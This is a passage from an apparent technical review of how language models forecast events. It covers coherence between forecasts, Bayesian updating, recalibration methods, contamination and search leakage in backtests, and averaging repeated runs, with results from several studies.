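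GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities became almost perfectly coherent when the researchers asked about all 14 events in one prompt. In separate sessions, a remark such as "my gut says the probability is around 70%" made them far less coherent.

Systems that search the web have a further source of inconsistency, because each question may lead them to different articles. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports that when GPT-5.1 with search answered ForecastBench questions and related ones, the sum of its probabilities for an event and its negation typically missed 100% by about 22 points. For three or more exclusive outcomes, the sum typically missed by about 47 points. Under support theory, people's probabilities for an event and its negation should add up to 100%.

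### Whether to impose coherence

Yuan, Alur and colleagues give the example of a system that puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote at 40%, and her chance of winning by at least 5% at 50%. The second can't be more likely than the first. The closest coherent pair is 45% and 45%, which has a lower total squared error than the original pair whatever the election result.

| Result | Total squared error at 40% and 50% | At 45% and 45% |
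|---|---|---|
| She wins by 5% or more | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| She wins by 1% to 5% | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Neither | 0.410 | 0.405 |

The corrected pair does better whatever happens. De Finetti proved that for any incoherent set of forecasts on linked questions, some coherent set has a better total Brier score in every outcome.

However, the guarantee covers only the total. If the real chances were 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the correction made it less accurate. This matters because a user often cares about one question and has the system answer the others only as a check. When Paleka and colleagues corrected GPT-4o-mini's forecasts this way, the forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but neither their accuracy nor their consistency on other checks reliably improved.

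A better correction would change the less well-supported forecast. Yuan, Alur and colleagues trained a small language model to do this. For each question, they generated its negation, a set of alternative outcomes and a series of broader and narrower versions. GPT-5.1 forecast all of them, and the small model revised each forecast using all the probabilities and reasoning together. Its training rewarded accuracy on past questions, coherence and staying close to the original forecasts. On 1,587 later questions, the methods changed the Brier score from 0.152 as follows.

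| Method | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% |
| Average of ten separate runs | −6.6% |
| Closest coherent set | −2.8% |
| Trained model without the reasoning | −2.7% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% |

The last method produced perfectly coherent forecasts that were less accurate than the originals. The first method is most fairly compared with the average of ten runs, since both require many extra forecasts. Its advantage over that average is under three percentage points.

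A coherent forecaster can be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar point out that someone certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent, and Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to every question passes several of their checks. A developer who rewarded only coherence could produce either kind of forecaster. Training on outcomes seems safer and may also improve coherence. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues in which such training reduced coherence violations, although it didn't target them. It therefore makes sense to treat incoherence as a warning that at least one forecast is wrong, and to go back to the evidence to find out which.

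### How far a forecast should move

Bayes' rule gives the correct revision when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. A 20% forecast has odds of 1 to 4. A report with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. A weaker report with a ratio of 1.2 raises the forecast only to 23%. Most news is closer to the weaker report, so a forecaster who follows events closely should usually move in small steps.

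The best human forecasters revise their probabilities as evidence arrives. In 2020, Atanasov and colleagues examined over 400,000 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project's tournament and found that the most accurate people revised often and by small amounts, while the least accurate tended to repeat their first answer or make rare, large changes. But those who made small revisions were more accurate because their initial forecasts were better. Small revisions may therefore be mostly a sign of a good first forecast, and a model told to copy them could stay too close to a bad one.

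A model asked the same question each day starts from scratch, so its revisions reflect random variation as well as news. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found that repeated forecasts of the same market question by Gemini 3.1 Pro had a standard deviation of about 9 points. Even without news, the difference between two such forecasts would have a standard deviation of about 13 points, which would hide most of the revisions that a good human forecaster makes.

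### Whether models revise correctly

Incoherence also makes revisions harder to judge. *From Prompts to Posteriors* notes that comparing a model's updates with Bayes' rule has limited meaning if its probabilities don't form a valid distribution.

 *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore tests coherence first, both in separate sessions and within a single chat.

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos compared models' revisions with those of the Metaculus crowd. They looked for moments when someone commented on a question, found a news article that matched the comment, and asked each model for a forecast with and without the article. Over 1,613 pairs of questions and articles, the models moved in the same direction as the crowd (up, down or not at all) only 21% to 35% of the time. Picking one of the three directions at random would match 33% of the time. When the researchers asked only for the direction,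 the best model matched the crowd 49% of the time.

They conclude that models respond too little to news, but the study's design may exaggerate the failure. When the models wrote their probabilities, they used a ten-point scale, but any movement by the crowd counted, however small. If the crowd rose from 60% to 61% and the model stayed at 6, that counted as a miss. Something other than the article may also have moved the crowd. Jhang adds that the study doesn't directly compare the sizes of the models' and the crowd's revisions. These problems don't so easily explain why the two larger reasoning models agreed with the crowd less often when they received all the news so far instead of only the latest item.

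Each item in Jhang's own experiment describes an everyday scene and a conclusion about it, then adds a new fact that human annotators had marked as strengthening or weakening the conclusion. In all 15 setups, the models' probabilities moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. When Jhang introduced the same facts with "Someone said that", the average movement shrank by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the setups. For OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, it fell from 25.3 points to about 20.

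A forecast should move somewhat less on hearsay than on an established fact. Suppose a fact holds in 60% of the cases where an event will happen and in 20% of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. If the speaker is right 80% of the time, the ratio for hearing the claim is 0.56/0.32, or 1.75, and a 20% forecast should rise to 30% instead of 43%. It should not fall unless the speaker is wrong more often than right. In the setups where Jhang reports reversals, models moved the wrong way more often after hearsay than after a fact. The small model OLMo-2, for example, did so in 22% of cases instead of 16%. This may be partly noise, because random variation reverses a small movement more easily than a large one. The experiment can't show whether the models discounted hearsay by the right amount, since the items have no known probabilities.

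### Counting the same report twice

A forecaster can judge each piece of evidence correctly and still combine the pieces wrongly. In the earlier example, the forecast was 20% and the report had a likelihood ratio of 3. If two newspapers carry that report, someone who treats the articles as independent multiplies the odds by 3 twice, which brings them to 9 to 4 and the forecast to 69%. The second article adds no evidence, so the forecast should still be 43%, and the mistake worsens the expected Brier score by 0.07. Treating a third copy as independent too would raise the forecast to 87%.

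Web searches make this mistake easy, because many of the pages they return repeat the same news agency story. One remedy is to find the copies and count the story once. Another is to shrink the effect of every item by raising its likelihood ratio to a power below 1. If two copies each have a likelihood ratio of 3, a power of one half corrects for the repetition exactly, since √3 × √3 = 3. But it also halves the effect, in log-odds, of two reports that really are independent.

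### Taking the arithmetic out of the model's hands

Instructing models to update step by step made their forecasts worse in the prompt experiment, so some researchers have a program do the updating. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, use the language model only to interpret evidence:

1. The system sets a starting probability from historical data if it can, and otherwise from the model's background knowledge.
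2. The model reads one piece of evidence at a time, without seeing the rest, and labels how strongly it supports each possible answer. It also names the original source.
3. The system keeps one item from each group that shares a source.
4. A program turns the labels into likelihoods and combines them with the starting probability by Bayes' rule.

The researchers compared LEAP with giving the same model the same evidence in one prompt. LEAP picked the right answer more often with all five models they tried. Its Brier score was clearly better with three of the models and slightly worse with the other two. They then tested LEAP with parts of the system removed, using a smaller set of questions.

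| Version | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| All evidence in one prompt | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| LEAP | 0.206 | 0.088 |
| LEAP without the starting probability | 0.281 | 0.213 |
| LEAP without grouping by source | 0.230 | 0.158 |
| LEAP without repeated readings of each item | 0.222 | 0.122 |

Without grouping, the calibration error nearly doubles, as one would expect if the system were counting the same reports several times. Extra computing doesn't explain LEAP's advantage, since averaging two ordinary forecasts with the same starting probability used about as many tokens and scored 0.250. However, some of the questions came from tests of finding facts online and were not forecasts.

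Murphy leaves the updating to the model but makes it keep a written record. After each search, the model revises a probability, a list of the main evidence on each side and a list of open questions. On ForecastBench's market questions, where the model also saw the market price, this improved the Brier score from about 0.045 to 0.025 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.044 to 0.028 with Gemini 3 Flash. With GPT-5.4 it made no clear difference. For the two Gemini models, the record also cut the variation between runs by about two thirds, so part of the improvement probably came from reduced noise.

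The updates can be large. One question asked whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the model's forecast fell to 5% after its first search, then jumped to 65% when it read that President Trump had ordered the change and Google Maps had adopted it. By Bayes' rule, that jump implies a likelihood ratio of about 35. The model then reconsidered the fact that the site used fixed images for its maps and submitted 28%, without a new search result. The average of all five runs was 57%, and the name did not appear.

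Murphy also tested explicit Bayesian updating and got the opposite result from Chen and colleagues. For 80 questions, a model rated how typical each set of search results would be if the event were going to happen and, separately, if it were not. A program turned the two ratings into a likelihood ratio and shrank it to allow for repeated evidence. The starting probabilities had a Brier score of about 0.136. The best version of this method scored 0.117, and the written record scored 0.088 on the same evidence. The comparison favoured the explicit method, because Murphy had chosen the amount of shrinkage that worked best on those questions.

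The two studies used different baselines. LEAP's read everything at once and answered in one pass, while Murphy's revised its forecast after every search. LEAP also rated items one at a time and removed duplicates, whereas Murphy's version rated a whole batch of search results together and shrank all the ratings by the same power. Judging how typical a page of search results would be if the event happens is also harder than judging which answer an article supports. Running LEAP on the evidence from Murphy's searches would show which of these differences matters.

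## Recalibrating a model against past outcomes

A forecaster's probabilities can be consistent with one another and move in the right direction after news, yet still be systematically too high or too close to 50%. Recalibration corrects such errors without changing the reasoning behind the forecasts. It uses a function that maps each stated probability to how often events given that probability have happened. The correction for Cleo's timid forecasts was a simple case.

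### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling has two parameters, a slope a and a constant b:

corrected log-odds = a × stated log-odds + b

A computer finds the values of a and b that give the corrected forecasts the best log score on past questions. A slope above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, a slope below 1 moves them towards it, and the constant raises or lowers all of them. For example, suppose the slope is 1.5, the constant is −0.5 and the forecast is 70% (all invented numbers). The log-odds are ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 1.27, and subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.77, which converts back to 68%. The forecast barely changes because the slope raises it and the constant lowers it. Both lower a forecast of 40%, which becomes 25%.

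Isotonic regression assumes no particular formula, only that a higher stated probability never gets a lower corrected one. Among all functions that meet this condition, it picks the one with the smallest squared error on past questions. If 5 of a model's ten 60% forecasts came true, along with 4 of its ten 70% forecasts and 8 of its ten 80% forecasts, the method merges the first two groups because the 70% forecasts came true less often than the 60% ones. It corrects both to 45% (9 out of 20) and leaves 80% unchanged. Because the method is so flexible, it can easily fit noise. Even among 50 events with a real chance of 70%, the observed frequency has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. Platt scaling, which estimates only two numbers from the whole record, was more accurate than isotonic regression in tests on the AIA Forecaster.

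Both methods preserve the order of the forecasts, apart from ties like the one at 45%, so they can improve calibration but not discrimination. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, applied a form of Platt scaling to forecasts by Claude Sonnet 4. This improved the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129 but left discrimination at 0.723. Changing the order takes extra information, such as the kind of question. Murphy's agent, for example, uses hierarchical Platt scaling, which fits separate but linked corrections to groups of questions.

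### Which way models err

The right slope and constant depend on how a model errs, and findings about these errors conflict. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 Metaculus questions resolved between 2019 and 2025. The average forecast exceeded the share of events that happened by 11.8 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7.1 for Claude and 14.0 for Gemini. The training data probably included some of the outcomes, since all three models were right with more than 95% confidence on 27.1% of the questions. Spiro argues that the real bias is larger than these figures, because a memorised outcome pulls a forecast towards the truth.

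Alur and colleagues concluded instead that models hedge towards 50%, and moving the system's forecasts away from 50% improved its score. Their individual examples are weaker evidence. In one, OpenAI's o3 gave a 60% chance that an index of US corporate bonds would rise over a month. It rose, but o3 had put the base rate at 61%, so 60% may have been about right. In another, o3 calculated that a swimming record that had stood for 14 years had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week, then cut its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknown risks.

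Other studies have found biases in both directions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found every tested model overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. The average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 12 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 39.5 for a version of GPT-5.2 that reasons at length. Lu found most models overconfident about events they considered likely, but when the prompt asked for a fictional script, two Claude models gave a probability of about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in football forecasts averaged over seven model versions, though averaging can hide opposite errors. Outside forecasting, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favour answering "yes" and others "no".

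Two invented models show how much the direction of the error matters. Each gives a probability of one third on half of its questions and two thirds on the other half. For the first model, which hedges, the events happen 20% and 80% of the time. For the second, which leans towards yes, they happen 20% and 50% of the time. A slope of 2 corrects the hedging model exactly, because it squares the odds, turning 1 to 2 into 1 to 4 and 2 to 1 into 4 to 1. A constant of −0.69 corrects the yes-leaning model exactly, because it halves the odds, turning 1 to 2 into 1 to 4 and 2 to 1 into 1 to 1. The table gives expected Brier scores.

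| Model | No correction | Slope of 2 | Constant of −0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 0.178 | 0.160 | 0.205 |
| Leans towards yes | 0.228 | 0.250 | 0.205 |

Applying the wrong correction makes both models' forecasts worse than leaving them uncorrected, and the yes-leaning model's forecasts become no better than a coin toss. The AIA Forecaster's slope would have raised a 60% forecast from one of Spiro's models to 67%, although events given mid-range probabilities tended to happen less often than those models predicted.

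Some of the conflict may come from ambiguous terms. When the yes-leaning model forecasts two-thirds, the event happens only half the time, which looks like overconfidence if you examine only the events it thinks likely. Lu's models were overconfident about likely events but fairly well calibrated below 10%, so part of their problem may have been a lean towards yes. "Underconfident" is ambiguous too. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses it for models that scored worse than a constant 50% when judging scientific evidence. Hedging alone can't explain those scores, because a forecast between 50% and the real chance always has a better expected score than 50% itself. More likely, the models' probabilities were too low on average. Telling them to start from 50%, the actual base rate, improved calibration modestly but made discrimination worse.

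No general rule about the direction of error seems safe. A user should fit both parameters on forecasts that the same model made, with the same prompt, about similar questions.

### A correction that reads the question

Dai and colleagues' Beta-Bernoulli calibrator uses both the question's wording and another model's forecast to produce a corrected forecast. The calibrator is a small language model with one billion parameters. It outputs a distribution over the event's possible probabilities, which is a mixture of five beta distributions. The mean of this distribution is the corrected forecast, and its variance measures the calibrator's uncertainty.

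The calibrator cannot learn how wide its distribution should be from outcomes alone. Beta(30,20) is narrower than Beta(3,2), but both have a mean of 60%, so a single yes or no is equally likely under either. Dai and colleagues therefore trained the calibrator on both the log score on the outcome and the match between its distribution and a histogram of human forecasts. The histogram showed individual forecasters' probabilities for Metaculus questions and the market's trading prices from opening to closing for Polymarket questions.

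They trained the calibrator on 7,824 questions that resolved before April 2025 and used the next 1,917 to choose its settings and to fit the simpler methods. The test set had 1,614 questions that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, after every model's training data ended. The table gives Brier scores.

| Model | Uncorrected | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Calibrator, outcomes only | Calibrator, both targets |
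|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.128 | 0.125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.157 | 0.139 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.142 | 0.137 | 0.135 | 0.133 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.151 | 0.141 | 0.138 | 0.137 |

In the test set, 17% of the events happened, so a constant forecast of 17% would have scored about 0.141. Before correction, all four models scored worse than that, and most of the weaker models' gain came from reaching that level. The calibrator beat the constant forecast by 0.004 to 0.016. It also raised Claude's discrimination from 0.723 to 0.742, which the simpler methods could not do.

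The comparison may understate how well Platt scaling can perform. Dai and colleagues applied the slope and constant to the probability itself, rather than to its log-odds, before converting the result with a logistic curve. In that form, no choice of slope and constant leaves well-calibrated probabilities unchanged.

The calibrator's advantage was clearest on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a source that none of the methods had been fitted to. It improved Qwen3-32B's score from 0.238 to 0.228, while Platt scaling worsened the score to 0.251 and isotonic regression worsened it to 0.244. A likely reason is that the simpler methods had been fitted to questions that mostly resolved no, so they lowered forecasts, but Kalshi's questions had a different mix of outcomes.

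The variance was also useful because forecasts with a higher variance tended to have larger errors. In the same experiment, the models' stated confidence was a poor guide to the size of their errors. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, though, the forecasts that models were most confident about were much more accurate than the rest, predicting the right result 73.1% of the time, compared with 49.8% for the least confident group.

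### Crowd forecasts or outcomes as the target

An outcome is unbiased but very noisy evidence of an event's probability. If the true probability is 70%, an outcome of 1 or 0 misses it by 30 or 70 percentage points, and the squared error averages 0.21. A crowd forecast that typically misses by ten points has a squared error of 0.01. One such forecast is therefore about as useful as 21 outcomes for fitting a correction, as long as the crowd is too high as often as it is too low. If the crowd is biased in the same direction on every question, adding questions does not remove the bias, and the corrected model will share it.

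Dai and colleagues trained the calibrator on each target separately. With Claude's forecasts, it scored 0.127 when trained on outcomes and 0.125 when trained on human forecasts. With Llama's, it scored 0.138 and 0.137, respectively. These differences are no larger than those between repeated training runs. Discrimination improved somewhat more when the calibrator was trained on human forecasts, from 0.729 to 0.744 for Claude and from 0.667 to 0.684 for Llama.

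They also deliberately distorted the human forecasts, while keeping the outcomes as a second target. Moving every human forecast halfway towards 50% gave a score of 0.157 with Claude, worse than leaving Claude uncorrected. Lowering every human forecast by ten percentage points did not worsen the score, but only because few of the events happened.

Human forecasts are therefore a good target when the crowd is accurate, as it was here, with a Brier score of 0.085 on the training questions. Some of that accuracy must come from Polymarket prices recorded shortly before closing, when traders may almost have known the answer. The experiment doesn't show that a crowd's early forecasts would work as well. Early forecasts would let a developer start correcting a model before any of the events had resolved, though the developer would still need outcomes to check the result.

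### Questions the model may have seen

People in a forecasting tournament answer before the events happen, so hindsight can't affect their record. A new model has no such record. Researchers usually create one by asking it questions whose outcomes are already known, but the answers may have been in its training data.

Contamination of this kind can cause a correction to make forecasts worse. For example, a model's 80% forecasts might come true 70% of the time on new questions but 90% of the time on old ones, because it has partly memorized some of the answers. A correction fitted to the old questions would raise 80% to 90%. On new questions, that would double the error from ten percentage points to twenty and worsen the expected Brier score by 0.03.

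Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, measured how much contamination can distort a comparison. He asked 15 models, without search, for probabilities on 254 questions from Manifold. Five of the models were small ones that run on a local computer, and ten were cloud models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The main set had 208 questions that resolved between June 2024 and March 2026. A clean set of 94 questions, 48 of them also in the main set, resolved after every model's training data ended. The table shows Brier scores for the average forecast of each group.

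| Group | Main set | Clean set |
|---|---|---|
| Ten cloud models | 0.254 | 0.312 |
| Five small models | 0.345 | 0.340 |
| How much worse the small models scored | 35.8% | 8.9% |

The small models scored about the same on both sets, but the cloud models lost most of their lead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on the right side of 50% for 69.9% of the questions that resolved before its training cutoff (when its training data end) and 44.2% of those that resolved later. The gap was 13.4% on the 48 clean questions from the main set, so the extra questions do not explain why it shrank.

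Douven attributes the change to contamination, but more recent training data could also explain it. A model's training data is legitimately more informative about the months just before and after its cutoff than about later ones, and most of the cloud models had later cutoffs than the small ones. Their training data would have included more recent news relevant to many of the older questions, even if it contained none of the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this effect can be large. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs. Relative to the crowd, four of the five did significantly better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, by up to 0.061 in Brier score. Zhang and Stadie also prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot separate the two explanations. The fall from 35.8% to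 8.9% is therefore best read as the combined effect of memorized answers and more recent information.

Even a faint memory of the outcome can improve a model's Brier score. If it moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the right answer, the Brier penalty, which is the squared error, falls to (1 − w)² times its original value. Moving halfway therefore removes 75% of the penalty, and moving 30% of the way removes 51%. Zhang and Stadie tested the effect by training two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, with the outcomes deleted for one copy. A single document stating the outcome improved the Brier score on a question by about 0.01, and 64 such documents improved it by 0.063.

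They then looked for a sudden drop in accuracy at the cutoffs of deployed models, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. They found a drop of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 and no significant drop for the others, though they could have missed drops smaller than about 0.05. Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date does not reliably solve the problem. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) attributes this to models being unable to judge which of their knowledge dates from before that date.

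### Leaks through search

Using only questions that resolved after the cutoff solves the problem for a model without search, but a model with search can still find the answer online. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of search results leaked. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) report leakage that seems far worse. They ran searches for 393 resolved Metaculus questions with Google's date filter set to the day each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41% a page contained the answer itself.

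The two figures differ partly because El Lahib and colleagues counted questions, collecting about 100 pages for each, while Alur and colleagues counted individual results. If each result had an independent 1.65% chance of leaking, a question with 100 results would have an 81% chance of at least one leak. The rate also depends on what the model searches for. When Alur and colleagues ran their system with GPT-OSS-120B, 17.09% of its queries leaked, affecting 57% of the questions. The system scored 0.1076 on the prediction-market questions and appeared to beat the market price, but they dismissed the result as illusory.

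Some leaks are hard to filter out. El Lahib and colleagues describe a missile-launch database that first appeared in 2017 but included launches up to 2023, and a 2016 article whose sidebar mentioned a later launch. Another page gave 2020 as its last update but reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. On 93 questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with the few most revealing ones.

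Archived copies of web pages keep out later edits, but the selection of pages can still reveal later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020. The search returned an article on how the Electoral College works, and that article is relevant to the date only because of the attack on the US Capitol in 2021.

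Leaked answers can bias recalibration. If a model finds the answer but gives it a probability of only 80% or 90%, it will look underconfident. A correction fitted to those forecasts will have too steep a slope, making forecasts too extreme on questions whose answers are not yet published.

### Short track records

Forecasting events that have not happened yet avoids both kinds of leak, but the model may be out of date by the time enough of them resolve. The Good Judgment Project could follow the same people for years, whereas the studies of calibration and contamination described here used Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 in the summer of 2026, and Opus 5 by October.

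A model can answer thousands of questions in a day, but resolved questions that it can't have seen are scarce. Estimating how often a model's 70% forecasts come true, to within five percentage points, takes about 320 forecasts near 70%, and more if the events are related. Isotonic regression needs that much data across the whole range of probabilities. Platt scaling can work with fewer forecasts because it uses all of them to estimate the same two numbers.

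A cautious user of a new model could start with the correction fitted to its predecessor and change it only as far as the new outcomes justify. This assumes that the two versions err in similar ways, which the user should check against the first few hundred resolved questions.

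## Averaging repeated answers from one model

Averaging several answers to the same question, a method psychologists first tried on people, reduces random error that recalibration leaves in place. Unlike recalibration, it doesn't require a record of past forecasts, which a new model lacks.

### The crowd within

The average guess of a crowd is usually more accurate than a typical member's guess. In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler showed that one person can produce a small version of this effect. They asked people factual questions, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States, and then asked for an unexpected second guess, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either one. An immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as another person's guess, and one made three weeks later helped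 about a third as much.

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tried to get the larger benefit without the wait. They had 101 students estimate the dates of 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. Half the students then estimated again. The others looked at their first estimates, assumed they were wrong, thought of reasons why, and used those reasons to make new estimates. The table shows how much averaging the two estimates typically reduced the error.

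| Source of the second estimate | Fall in error (percentage points) | Estimates on opposite sides of the true date |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, asked again | 0.3 | 7.9% |
| Same person, assuming the first was wrong | 4.1 | 13.6% |
| Another participant | 7.1 | 17.6% |

The last column shows why averaging helps. If the true date is 1800 and the guesses are 1810 and 1820, their average is 15 years off, no better than picking one at random. If the guesses are 1810 and 1780, on opposite sides of the true date, their average is only 5 years off. When people merely repeat themselves, their second guess rarely falls on the opposite side from their first.

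Of the 50 students who followed the instruction, 12 became less accurate. Critics have also argued that the instruction's advantage over asking again disappears when the accuracy measure doesn't depend on how often people repeat their first answer exactly. The basic effect is better established, and Herzog and Hertwig (2013) cite studies of it going back to 1932.

### Why the average scores better

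Averaging two forecasts of a yes-or-no event improves the Brier score, even though the forecasts can't fall on opposite sides of the outcome, which counts as 0 or 1. The improvement comes from squaring the errors, which gives large ones disproportionate weight. Suppose a model answers 40% on one run and 80% on another, and the event happens. The two answers score 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20, while a single forecast of 60% scores 0.16, and lower is better.

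| Outcome | Score of 40% | Score of 80% | Average of the two scores | Score of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Event doesn't happen | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The average forecast saves 0.04 either way. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which states that for any curve that bends upwards, as squared error does, the value at the average is never higher than the average of the values. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use an exact version from 1994:

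(p̄ − o)² = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − o)² − (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

Here p̄ is the average forecast and o is the outcome. The left side is the squared error of the average forecast, and the right side is the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. Since a variance is never negative, the average forecast can't score worse than the individual forecasts do on average. It can easily score worse than the best of them, as the 60% average does in both rows of the table.

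The median has no such guarantee. If three runs give 20%, 20% and 95% and the event happens, the median's squared error is 0.64, while the average of the three runs' squared errors is 0.43.

### How much error averages away

For each question, call the mean of all the answers a model might give its centre. Averaging reduces only the variation around the centre. If v is the variance of the answers, the expected Brier score for the average of n independent answers is

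(centre − outcome)² + v/n

Alur and colleagues scored the AIA Forecaster's agents on 498 questions, both for one run and for the mean of ten. Those two scores are enough to calculate the scores for other numbers of runs.

| Runs averaged | Brier score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1182 | Measured |
| 2 | 0.1159 | Formula |
| 5 | 0.1145 | Formula |
| 10 | 0.1140 | Measured |
| 15 | 0.1138 | Formula |
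| No limit | 0.1135 | Formula |

Five runs should capture 80% of the possible gain. This fits what Alur and colleagues found on their larger set of 1,610 questions. They drew samples from 50 stored forecasts per question, and the score improved sharply between one forecast and five, but only modestly between five and fifteen. On the smaller set, the choice of average made little difference. The median of ten forecasts scored 0.1138, and the mean without the highest and lowest scored 0.1142.

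Averaging an unlimited number of runs would lower the single run's score by only about 4%. Some of the remaining score comes from uncertainty that no forecaster could remove, and some comes from error that all the runs share. The AIA Forecaster's correction for forecasts that are too close to 50% shifts the centre of the runs' forecasts. It improved the score by 0.0064, more than unlimited sampling would.

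Unlike such a correction, averaging can also improve discrimination, because it changes some forecasts more than others and so can reorder them. When Turtel and colleagues took the median of five answers from their Brier-trained model, discrimination rose from 0.751 to 0.771, while calibration error changed little, from 0.057 to 0.060.

Contradictions between forecasts also have a random part and a fixed part. Yuan, Alur and colleagues averaged ten runs of GPT-5.1 with search. The sum of its probabilities for an event and its negation typically missed 100% by about 22 points before averaging and 11 after. For sets of three or more exclusive outcomes, the typical miss fell only from 47 points to 42. If the runs are independent, noise accounts for about 85% of the squared error for the pairs but only about a quarter for the larger sets. The model seems to give whole sets of outcomes too much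 or too little probability on every run, which averaging more runs won't fix.

### What a single answer hides

Many tests of language models record one answer per question. If the model in the earlier example answers 80% and the event happens, the test records a score of 0.04 but does not show that another run might have scored 0.36. One answer gives no estimate of the variance, so treating it as the model's settled forecast in effect assumes that the variance is zero.

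Alur and colleagues warn that error bars that account only for the choice of questions greatly understate how much a model's performance varies. They found that single-answer scores were unstable even over 1,610 questions. The AIA agents' scores imply that answers to the same question have a standard deviation of about seven percentage points. That variation would typically move the score on a 100-question test by about 0.005, half the usual gap between good forecasters. Turtel and colleagues found that the ranking of some of their training rewards changed when they scored the median of five answers instead of individual answers.

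### Ways to make answers differ

Aitchison and colleagues attribute differences between repeated runs to the sampling temperature, different search results, and small numerical variations in the hardware, which users generally can't switch off. The table compares three tests on forecasting questions.

| Test | What could vary between runs | Forecasts combined | Brier score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
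| Alur and colleagues | Searches and reasoning | Mean of 10 | 0.1182, 0.1140 |
| Yuan, Alur and colleagues | Searches and reasoning | Mean of 10 | 0.1517, 0.1417 |
| Turtel and colleagues, Brier-trained model | Reasoning only | Median of 5 | 0.1648, 0.1610 |

Averaging helped in all three, but the models and questions differ too much to show how much separate searches contribute.

A larger gain from averaging may only mean that the single answers were worse. Suppose two models give the same forecast on average, but one model's answers have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and the other's 15. Averaging ten runs improves the first model's score by about 0.002 and the second's by 0.020, yet the second still ends up slightly worse. Variation between runs is useful when it keeps the same error from appearing in every run.

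A higher temperature can make the average more informative because the model gives answers it would otherwise rarely give. The closest direct comparison involves judging answers rather than forecasting events. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), a model scored four responses to find the best one. Its accuracy with one sample was about 72% at every temperature. With eight samples, it rose to 77.1% at a temperature of 0 and 81.5% at a temperature of 1. But *Stable LLM Ensemble* (2025), which also did not test forecasts of events, found that raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.5 helped only when the prompt contained representative examples instead of random ones.

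A misleading phrase in a question can bias every run in the same direction. If the question is worded differently in each run, that error varies between runs, and averaging can reduce it. Models often change their answers when a question is reworded, as the consistency checks on o1-mini showed, but those checks did not measure whether averaging across wordings improves accuracy.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues tested whether asking a model related questions works better than repeating the original one. A model trained to combine forecasts improved the Brier score by 9.3% when given forecasts on related questions, and by 8.9% when trained and run on ten forecasts of the original question instead. The related questions therefore had no clear advantage in accuracy (p = 0.78), though they made the forecasts much more consistent with one another.

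**Searches and evidence.** Running a separate search for each forecast can reduce errors that come from missing information, because one search may find what another missed. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (Jajal, Mucha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does its research only once. Twelve agents prepare a file on a proposed company merger. Another model then reads the file and forecasts the outcome five times at a temperature of 0.2, and the system takes the median. Its largest errors came mostly from information missing from the file, a gap that all five forecasts shared.

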